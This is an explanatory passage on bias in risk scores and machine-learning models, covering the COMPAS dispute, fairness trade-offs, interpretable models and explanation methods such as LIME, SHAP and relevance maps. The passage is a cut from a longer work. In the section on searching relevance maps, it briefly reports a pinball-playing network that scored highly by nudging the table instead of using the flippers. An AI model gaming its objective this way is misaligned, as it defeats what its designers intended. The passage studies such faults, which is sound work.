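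ProPublica took its method from a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release program. In that study, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army found that a different risk score wrongly classed 42.7% of African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men. He urged prisons and jails to run the same simple count on their own scores.

### The number put on race

Race was correlated with age and criminal history in the Broward data, so the reporters also tried to separate race from these other factors. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. The outcome was a medium or high score, and the factors were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person later reoffended. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than otherwise similar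 white defendants to get a higher score, and 77% more likely to get a higher violence score.

The 45% applies to one kind of defendant. The regression's constant, −1.526, corresponds to a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, facing a felony charge, who did not reoffend. His predicted chance of a medium or high score is 1/(1 + e^1.526), or 17.9%. The coefficient for being black is 0.477, which raises the chance to 25.9% for an otherwise identical black man, 45% higher than the white man's. If both men have five prior offences, their chances are 45% for the white man and 57% for the black man, which is only 26% higher.

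The regression is also a surrogate model, and the reporters had to fit it without defendants' answers about jobs, schooling or drug use. If those answers correlate with race and COMPAS uses them, the surrogate's race coefficient will absorb part of their effect. The coefficient therefore can't show whether COMPAS uses a proxy for race, or whether its inputs are good reasons for a higher score.

### The maker's reply

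In a 2016 reply, Northpointe grouped defendants by label rather than by outcome and compared how often the label was wrong for each race (summarised in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein, 2019). On ProPublica's counts, 63% of black defendants rated higher risk reoffended (1,369 of 2,174), as did 59% of white defendants (505 of 854). A judge could therefore reasonably have read a "higher risk" label in much the same way for both groups.

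ProPublica had printed these figures in its own article. The accuracy of the "low risk" label differed a little more by race. It was correct for 65% of the black defendants who received it and 71% of the white ones. Northpointe also complained that the reporters had not given overall accuracy by race, which was 64% for black defendants and 67% for white ones.

The academics Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with the company, arguing in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased.

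The company's standard does expose a different fault in Broward County. ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women, so the same label meant a higher chance of reoffending for men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it.

### Why both sides can be right

The two sides used different denominators. ProPublica divided the number of wrongly flagged people by the number who did not reoffend, and Northpointe divided it by the number who were flagged. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't make both fractions the same across the groups.

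To see why, suppose a group has *N* people, of whom a share *p* reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

1. The score correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N* people.
2. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. The number of false flags is TPR × *p* × *N* × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
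3. The false positive rate (FPR) divides the false flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who did not reoffend.

*N* cancels, which leaves

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those the score flags reoffend (PPV) and the score flags 60% of those who reoffend (TPR). In the first group, half reoffend. The score flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and, since only 60% of flags are correct, 200 of the 500 others, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 30% reoffend. The score flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of about 17%. A person who won't reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though PPV and TPR are the same in both.

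Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17% would make the two groups' rates equal, but to do this without making its flags less reliable, the score would have to catch only 26% of the group's reoffenders instead of 60%. This conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in 2016, and other researchers proved related results at about the same time.

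The formula also shows that the difference in reoffending made a good part of the Broward disparity unavoidable, but not all of it. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If white defendants had also reoffended at a rate of 51%, with PPV and TPR unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%. The remaining gap to black defendants' 45% comes from TPR, since COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones.

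This explanation doesn't apply to every model. The invented borrowers in the lending example defaulted at the same rate on both sides of town, so a difference in default rates can't explain the extra refusals in the east.

Choosing between the fractions depends on values. A defendant who won't reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge interpreting a score needs the predictive value. And *p* itself may be biased, because the records count arrests rather than crimes. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded rates will be 30% and 20%. A score that predicts those arrests equally well for both groups will satisfy Northpointe's standard, and no outcome audit that uses the same records will detect the bias.

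### A mistake in the data

In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found a mistake that both sides had missed. ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could be followed for two full years. Among people assessed after that date, the reporters kept those who had reoffended and dropped those who had not. For example, a man assessed in September 2014 stayed in the data if he was arrested that December, but was dropped if he had no new arrest.

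This wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein recalculated the main figures by race.

| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| "Higher risk" label correct | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| "Low risk" label correct | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
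| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The mistake barely changes ProPublica's main finding. It added only people who reoffended, and the false positive rate is calculated from people who did not. The false negative rate could have changed, but the added reoffenders had nearly the same mix of scores as the others.

The correction weakens the company's figures more, because predictive value depends on how many people reoffend. About half of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk did not reoffend within two years, and the difference between the groups in this share grows from four points to six. The labels still mean roughly similar things for both groups, but a "higher risk" label predicts reoffending less accurately than either side had reported.

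By 2019 many researchers had tested fairness methods on these files without noticing that reoffenders were over-represented. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) attributes the dataset's popularity to the habit of comparing new methods on whatever data earlier papers used. Barenstein could find the mistake because the data had been published, but he found it three years after publication, using a simple plot of how many people were assessed each week.

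### Reconstructing the formula

One group tried to work out the formula itself. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, started from the equation in the company's guide for practitioners, which describes the violence score like this:

score = −*w*₁(age) − *w*₂(age at first arrest) + *w*₃(history of violence) + *w*₄(vocation and education) + *w*₅(history of noncompliance)

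The guide doesn't give the weights. The last three terms are subscales that each add up several questionnaire items, and Rudin and colleagues assumed that these could only raise the score. If so, a person with no criminal record whose current arrest is their first, and who has the least risky answers elsewhere, should get the lowest possible score for their age. On a plot of everyone's raw score against age, these people would form the bottom edge of the points, and the equation implied that this edge should be a straight line.

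The bottom edge of the scores was curved. For the general score, it fell by 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. For the violence score, it curved more sharply, falling by 0.205 points a year below age 22 and by 0.025 above 48. Each curve is based on only about 100 people, and the researchers couldn't check the assumption about the least risky answers for the subscales on work, education and drugs, for which they had no data. But the scores come straight from a computer program, so there should be little noise that could make a straight line look curved.

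They then subtracted the age curve from each person's general score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race, using criminal history, age at assessment and age at first arrest. Adding race reduced the typical error (the root mean square) only slightly, from 0.520–0.572 points across four methods to 0.506–0.562. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are accounted for, and that ProPublica's regression was misleading.

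ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The preprint of *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* says, not quite accurately, that the regression assumed a linear effect of age. The published version (2020) says more carefully that ProPublica's assumptions about age disagree with the data. That objection holds, because on the reconstructed curve a 26-year-old scores 0.74 points more than a 44-year-old purely because of age, but the regression treats the two as the same age. If black defendants within a band tend to be younger, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race, an error that can also occur when a straight line is fitted to a curve.

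It is less clear that the reconstruction clears COMPAS. Adding race slightly reduced the errors in all four methods, and a small reduction can hide a noticeable difference in scores. About half of the defendants were black. If race were unrelated to the other inputs, the linear model's improvement from 0.572 to 0.562 would correspond to an average difference between black and other defendants of √[4 × (0.572² − 0.562²)], or about 0.2 points. For a young defendant, an age difference of nearly four years has the same effect. The difference might come from the missing answers about work and education, which could be fair predictors, proxies for race, or both. The published version claims only that COMPAS need not depend on race once race's links with age and past offences are set aside, which the evidence supports.

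### The replies

The journal that published the paper invited six sets of comments, which Rudin and colleagues quoted and answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, writing for the company, objected that the equation in the guide was "clearly informal" and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had conjectured, and asked how readers were supposed to know that the equation was informal.

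The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts past arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When the researchers redid the analysis with arrests, a clearer link between the score and criminal history began to appear. Their original paper had suggested that this link was strangely weak, but that may have been partly because their reconstruction of COMPAS used the wrong input.

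The company also pointed out that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic, but this doesn't help the person being scored. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, raised a related problem with the Wisconsin ruling, which relied on judges' freedom to discount the score. If the formula is a trade secret, the judge understands it no better than the defence does. Sarah Desmarais, a researcher on risk assessment, thought COMPAS got too much attention given its obvious flaws and the many alternatives. Greg Ridgeway, a criminologist, observed that the long questionnaire also identifies defendants' needs.

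Chouldechova's comments addressed the surveys' argument most directly. She wrote that bias caused by unrepresentative data can be just as hard to spot in a simple model as in a black box, and cited audits that had revealed unfairness with very simple statistics. Rudin and colleagues replied that in many real cases an interpretable model would make bias much easier to detect. They asked whether ProPublica would have written its article if everyone had known that COMPAS was a simple function of age and criminal history. Their point may well explain why the reporters picked COMPAS over other scores, but it isn't evidence that a readable formula would have revealed the unequal errors.

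### Unequal errors and unknown reasons

The unequal error rates are about as well established as any finding in the surveys' cases. Reporters found them by counting errors, without seeing the formula, and the inequality remained after a serious correction to the data. The formula alone wouldn't have revealed it, because the false positive rate also depends on who is later arrested.

Outcome records don't show why a formula produces its scores. If two formulas gave each defendant in Broward County the same score, their outcome records would be identical, even if one used only past arrests and the other used defendants' answers about how hard it was to find a job. Unequal errors don't imply a hidden input, either. Rudin and colleagues found that a transparent model that used only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

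At St George's, Collier got an answer in minutes by changing an applicant's race and sex on the screen. The reporters couldn't run that kind of test on COMPAS because they had only finished scores. An agency that uses COMPAS could change the answers about work or education and see whether the score changes. It would learn more about possible proxies this way than from any regression on the Broward files.

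Outcome records are also of little use to someone whose own score is wrong. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He eventually found the mistake, but without the scoring formula he couldn't show that it had changed his score.

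## Biases found by looking inside the model

The Broward records showed that COMPAS raised more false alarms about black defendants, but not which questionnaire answers caused them. In a few other cases, someone examined a model, or an explanation of one, and found a fault that error counts had not revealed. These cases are the best evidence for the surveys' claim that explanations reveal bias. They come from medicine and image recognition, and involve misleading patterns in data rather than disparities between social groups. None of the faulty models was being used to make decisions about real people.

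### How to read an additive model

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[*y*]) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

E[*y*] is the expected outcome, such as a patient's probability of death, and *b* is a baseline. The learning algorithm fits the curves *f* to past cases. In a linear model every curve must be a straight line, but here a curve can stay flat up to age 50 and then climb. The function *g* puts the expected outcome on a scale where the curves' contributions can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes this is usually the log odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

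Each curve shows how many points an input adds to the score at each of its values. Developers centre the curve so that its average contribution is zero, so values above zero raise the predicted risk and values below zero lower it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) shows the age curve from a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. The curve sits at −0.27 until about 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Roughly one patient in ten died, which corresponds to a baseline score of −2.2. If all the other inputs contributed nothing, an 86-year-old would score −1.85, and 1/(1 + e^1.85) gives a 14% chance of death. A 40-year-old would score −2.47, or 8%.

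One curve per input can't express combinations, such as a cancer that is more dangerous in a young patient than in an old one. Caruana and colleagues therefore add terms for selected pairs of inputs, each shown as a coloured grid. Their pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 grids. Microsoft's current version of the method, the explainable boosting machine, builds each curve from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The city of Amsterdam chose this kind of model to screen welfare applications.

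### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so a coin toss scores 0.5.)

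Another model in the project was a set of readable if-then rules. Caruana (2017) reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers took this finding to the doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger for such patients and thought this danger was probably why the pattern was real. Asthmatics noticed breathing trouble early and came in sooner, and hospitals admitted them at once, often to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

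A model trained on those records learns to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it may send home patients with asthma, who would then lose the care that had kept their death rate low.

The team decided against the neural network. Nobody had found the asthma rule inside it, but the researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the network had too. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about faults they couldn't see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and the network would then have learned to send them home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change the asthma weight by hand.

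Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team hadn't noticed. Caruana adds heart disease, and explains that the rule learner had never produced rules about chest pain or heart disease. In effect, the original team had read the rules as a surrogate for the network, but the rules left out some of the dangerous patterns.

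The additive model confirmed a known fault involving asthma and raised a new suspicion about lung disease and chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating further before editing those terms. A strange gap in the middle of the heart-rate curve also led them to discover that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero.

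The asthma rule is the best reason in this section to read a model, because it would have passed an outcome audit. Asthmatics did die less often, so their low scores were accurate, and would have been on any test files from the same hospitals. A simple table of death rates by condition would also have shown the pattern, but only if someone had thought to check asthma. With a readable model, the reader can see every input, including the ones nobody suspects.

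Discovering the bias took medical knowledge as well as reading the model. The rule looked wrong to people who knew some medicine, and doctors had to explain why the data contained it. Their explanation is plausible but rests on their knowledge of how hospitals treated such patients. The 2015 paper states it as fact, whereas in Caruana's account the doctors said "probably".

Whether the rule is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the rule. He also advises keeping awkward inputs in the data, including race and sex, so that their effect appears on a curve where someone can see and correct it. If asthma were deleted, the model might still recover part of the pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 inputs. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) warns readers to look out for jumps at round numbers,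 which nearly always come from human habits or policies.

### LIME and SHAP

A deep neural network has no such curves, so people need a post hoc explanation to understand why it made a prediction. Two of the best-known methods work with almost any model because they only require running it on inputs and recording its outputs.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a small surrogate model around a single prediction, such as a classifier's label of "wolf" for a picture.

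1. Perturb the input. LIME divides the picture into patches and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
2. Query the model. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the probability of "wolf".
3. Weight by nearness. Copies that still resemble the original count for more.
4. Fit a simple model. LIME fits a linear model with one weight per patch, and usually shows only the few patches with the largest weights.

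In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

over the altered copies *z*, subject to a limit on how many patches *g* may use. Here *f* is the black box and π(*z*) is the weight for nearness.

Suppose a picture has only two patches, an animal and the snow behind it. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.8 for the snow alone, 0.2 for the animal alone and 0.1 when both patches are grey. The linear model 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × animal fits all four numbers exactly, and its weights show that the classifier is mostly detecting snow. A linear model rarely fits a real black box this well, and when it doesn't, the weights depend on how the analyst defines nearness. The wolf and husky classifier in the surveys comes from the paper that introduced LIME, where researchers deliberately built in the snow bias for an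 experiment with people.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the inputs. It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

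Suppose a lender's model predicts a default risk of 20% on average and 50% for one applicant. The 30-point difference has to be divided between her missed payments and her address. The model would predict 35% from her missed payments alone and 25% from her address alone.

| Order in which SHAP reveals the inputs | Missed payments | Address |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, then address | +15 | +15 |
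| Address, then missed payments | +25 | +5 |
| Average | +20 | +10 |

The shares always add up to the gap, which isn't always true of LIME's weights. But the number of orders grows very fast with the number of inputs. Ten inputs can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so the software usually uses shortcuts or samples.

An applicant who sees that her address added ten points learns something she couldn't have learned from any record of outcomes. But she can't tell from the number whether the lender had a good reason to use addresses, and it would look suspicious to her only if she knew that address can be a proxy for race.

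### A horse classifier that relied on copyright tags

For pictures, researchers often display feature attributions as a relevance map, which colours each pixel by its share in the prediction. One way to calculate the shares is layer-wise relevance propagation. It begins with the network's score for a class, such as "horse", and passes the score backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels:

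*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the share held by unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is how much unit *i* contributed to unit *j*. If a unit's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. In the basic version, each step preserves the total, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used this method to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises thousands of small patches of an image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The network's average precision was much higher on sheep, at 74% against 50%, but only slightly higher on horses, at 82% against 80%.

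For images of horses, the network's relevance map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector map put nearly all the relevance in the bottom left corner. The researchers looked closely at that corner and found a copyright tag. Removing the tag changed the Fisher vector map completely but hardly affected the network's.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, followed this up with a more direct test. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures. They pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.)

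In this case the explanation did lead to the discovery. The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so the classifier's score didn't reveal the problem, and Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the tags had gone unnoticed in a collection of 9,963 images. The bright corner on the map gave a reason to suspect the tag, and pasting the tag onto the picture of a Ferrari confirmed that it changed the classifier's answer. Collier ran the same kind of test at St George's, but he already had a good idea of what to change. The classifier was a research model on a benchmark, so the fault harmed nobody.

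The same maps showed that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water under them. Boats usually are on water, so this cue, unlike a copyright tag, isn't peculiar to this collection. But a classifier that depends on water would probably do badly with a boat on a trailer. The deep network's lead of under seven points on the standard test gave little sign of this weakness.

### Searching thousands of maps

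People found the horse tag by looking at individual maps, which is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to sort the maps first. The computer makes a relevance map for every picture in a class and shrinks the maps to the same small size. It then groups similar maps, and a statistic called the eigengap indicates how many clearly separate groups there are. A person can look at a few groups instead of hundreds of maps.

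The relevance maps for horse pictures fell into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Since only a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, this is consistent with a classifier that used the tag when it was present and other cues when it wasn't.

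The method also found a new bias in the deep neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads other pictures at the edges. Aeroplane photographs mostly have plain blue sky at their borders, and the network had learned to treat the resulting padding as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly.

They had missed this cue when they went through the maps for all 20 classes by eye. Bach and colleagues had gone further in 2015 and concluded that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. They divided the average relevance per pixel outside a box around the object by the average inside it, and by that measure aeroplanes were among the classes for which their network used the least context. A person who finds nothing odd in a sample of maps has learned rather little,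 and even a summary number can miss a cue that appears in only some of the pictures.

After the computer separates the hurdles from the copyright tags, somebody still has to judge that hurdles are a weak but sensible clue and that a tag is not a sensible one.

The relevance map seems less essential in another of the 2019 examples. A network had learned to play a video pinball game at a superhuman level, and its relevance maps did not highlight the flippers. The researchers then watched it play and found that it moved the ball by nudging the table, which the software allowed without penalty. Anyone watching the screen could have seen that the flippers weren't moving.

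It is uncertain how far these successes carry over to ordinary use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that the wolf and horse demonstrations conflict with studies in which people struggled to find spurious cues using explanations.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, even a different style of lettering, would then predict the diagnosis perfectly.

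DeGrave and colleagues built their own models in the same way, using 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays that other researchers had collected from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The models did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse when tested on the original collection. This surprised the researchers, because the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

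They then made saliency maps, another kind of relevance map, to find out what the models were using. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right, arrows that authors had added to journal figures, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a second type of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. It altered the lungs, but it also frequently added or removed these letters.

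To check, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by a factor of about a million (13.85 on the log scale), and its odds for the positive image fell by a factor of nearly 300. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported *p*-values imply that only four of these raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, and that none lowered the positive image's odds as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

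The researchers suspected the data when they saw how earlier teams had assembled it, and the drop in accuracy on Spanish X-rays supported the suspicion before anyone made a map. The maps didn't lead to the discovery, but they helped to identify the cues. A developer needs to know what the cues are, because cropping out the lettering would still leave the shoulders in the image.

The maps also showed a difference in patients' position that the outside test could have missed because it existed in both collections. A model that relied on it would keep part of its accuracy in Spain for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing in new hospitals isn't enough and that hospitals should require explainable AI before they deploy such models. Their evidence for the first point is good, but it supports the second only if someone follows up the maps with tests like the marker swap,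 because a highlighted diaphragm could mean many things. They studied reconstructions of published models, and their results don't show that any hospital had relied on one of those models.

Researchers can look for spurious cues in a dataset without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) trains small detector models that each respond to one kind of cue, such as the sharpness of an image. If a sharpness detector can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could too. The detectors found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A slight difference in sharpness across the whole picture would be hard to recognise on a relevance map, because the map shows where a model found its evidence. But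 a detector finds only the kind of cue that its makers thought of.

### A gait model and the right foot

A more recent case shows how easy it is to accept an explanation too soon. In *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, Sadeghsalehi (2025) trained neural networks to recognise medical conditions from the way people walk. Each person wore four motion sensors, on the head, the lower back and both feet. Each network turns every sensor's signal into a list of 128 numbers and gives each list an attention weight. The four weights add up to 100%, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the lists.

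The network that separated patients with hip osteoarthritis from healthy people gave 71.0% of the weight to the right foot and 0.1% to the left. The one that recognised stroke patients gave 77.4% to the right foot and practically nothing to the left. Doctors compare the two sides of the body when they assess these conditions, so Sadeghsalehi checked the published description of the dataset. He reports that it lists 15 right and 0 left for the osteoarthritis patients, and 47 right, 2 left and 0 "ambidextrous" for the stroke patients. He concludes that nearly all of the patients had the problem on their right side, and that the network had exposed a hidden bias in the data.

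That may be correct, but the figures are odd. The 47/2/0 may count patients by handedness instead of by the side of the body the stroke affected, since "ambidextrous" can describe a person but not a stroke. The three numbers also add up to 49, but the paper reports 47 stroke patients. The osteoarthritis figures cover only 15 of 44 patients.

Another of Sadeghsalehi's results fits this explanation poorly. In a network that distinguished stroke from Parkinson's disease, the right foot sensor got 1.5% of the weight. If nearly all the stroke patients had a weak right leg, that sensor should have been useful there too. He suggests that the network learned to avoid a misleading sensor, but nothing in its training would have indicated that the sensor was misleading.

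A simpler possibility is that both feet carry much the same information and the network came to rely on one of them by chance. Two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, and he trained only one network for each task. His narrow confidence intervals for the weights come from resampling the people in the test set, so they don't show what a second training run would have produced. The test sets were also tiny, with two osteoarthritis patients in one and eight stroke patients in the other.

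The attention weights gave reason to suspect a bias, and checking the dataset's documentation was a reasonable next step. The evidence still lacks an equivalent of the Ferrari test. Someone could swap the left and right signals, retrain the network several times, or try it on patients whose left side is known to be weak. Until then, this is only a possible bias suggested by an explanation, in a model that nobody has deployed.

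### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would instead argue that if the developers in these cases had used models that people can read, nobody would have needed relevance maps or surrogates. Her first objection to explaining black boxes is that the explanations are not fully faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

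An explanation can also match a model's predictions for the wrong reasons, which is Rudin's complaint about ProPublica's regression. She suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Even a correct saliency map may explain little, because it shows which region of an image mattered but not how the model used it. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers who print only the map for the correct label make the method look better than it is.

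These objections are strongest against surrogates meant to stand in for a whole model and weaker against a narrow claim that someone can test. The relevance map of the horse picture was a very incomplete account of the Fisher vector classifier, but it correctly showed that the tag in the corner drove the classifier's answer. Researchers confirmed this by adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, which the classifier then labeled a horse.

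Rudin's other main claim is that people rarely have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. She calls the trade-off a myth, at least for structured data, such as tables that list people's age, income or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy by more than that. *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, which she wrote with David Carlson, goes further and says that readers can "pretty much always" find a model that is both accurate and interpretable.

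Her best-known example is a model with three rules that she reports to be as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The resulting rules plainly treat young men differently from young women, but they don't show how the model's errors differ by race.

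Caruana and colleagues compared AUCs on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. Their results mostly support Rudin on accuracy.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
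| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs outperforms both black boxes on pneumonia and does about as well as the better one on readmission. Logistic regression is noticeably worse on readmission, and in the 1990s it trailed the neural network by 0.09 on the other pneumonia dataset. So the most familiar readable model is sometimes less accurate, and a developer who tries only that one may wrongly conclude that a black box is necessary.

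The readmission model also supports Lipton's argument that a model with a simple form can still be hard to read. It has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues show only the six that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients. A post hoc method would produce a similar list, although the contributions here are exact rather than approximate. But someone who reads only the top six terms for a few patients could easily miss an asthma rule further down the list.

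Chouldechova's point that bias can be hard to spot even in a simple model also applies here. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models on the X-rays, including a logistic regression on features from a standard image network, and the drop in accuracy at new hospitals didn't shrink. The regression wasn't readable in Rudin's sense, because its inputs had no clear meaning, but it shows that a simpler model can rely on the same kinds of cues.

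Rudin's position is hardest to defend for images. The horse, aeroplane and X-ray faults all occurred in image classifiers, where a scorecard of individual pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage there and that interpretability is harder to define, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. She also concedes that an explanation would have been enough in at least one case, in which a network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which described the machine and not the patient. She writes that the problem would have been noticed with an interpretable "or even an explainable model".

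She also admits that readable models take more expert time, that finding the best one can be a very hard computing problem, and that a company can't easily charge for a model that fits on an index card. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A court or hospital could then see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing a model it can read.

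## Audits with access to an organisation's records

Rudin's rule concerns a model's form, but a model that anyone can read may still predict the wrong thing or burden one group more than another through inputs that look harmless. Investigators with access to internal records found such faults in a score used by American hospitals, a fraud check on Dutch students and a welfare model in Amsterdam. Both Dutch models were readable, but the investigators still had to compare groups to find the bias.

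### A health score that predicted cost

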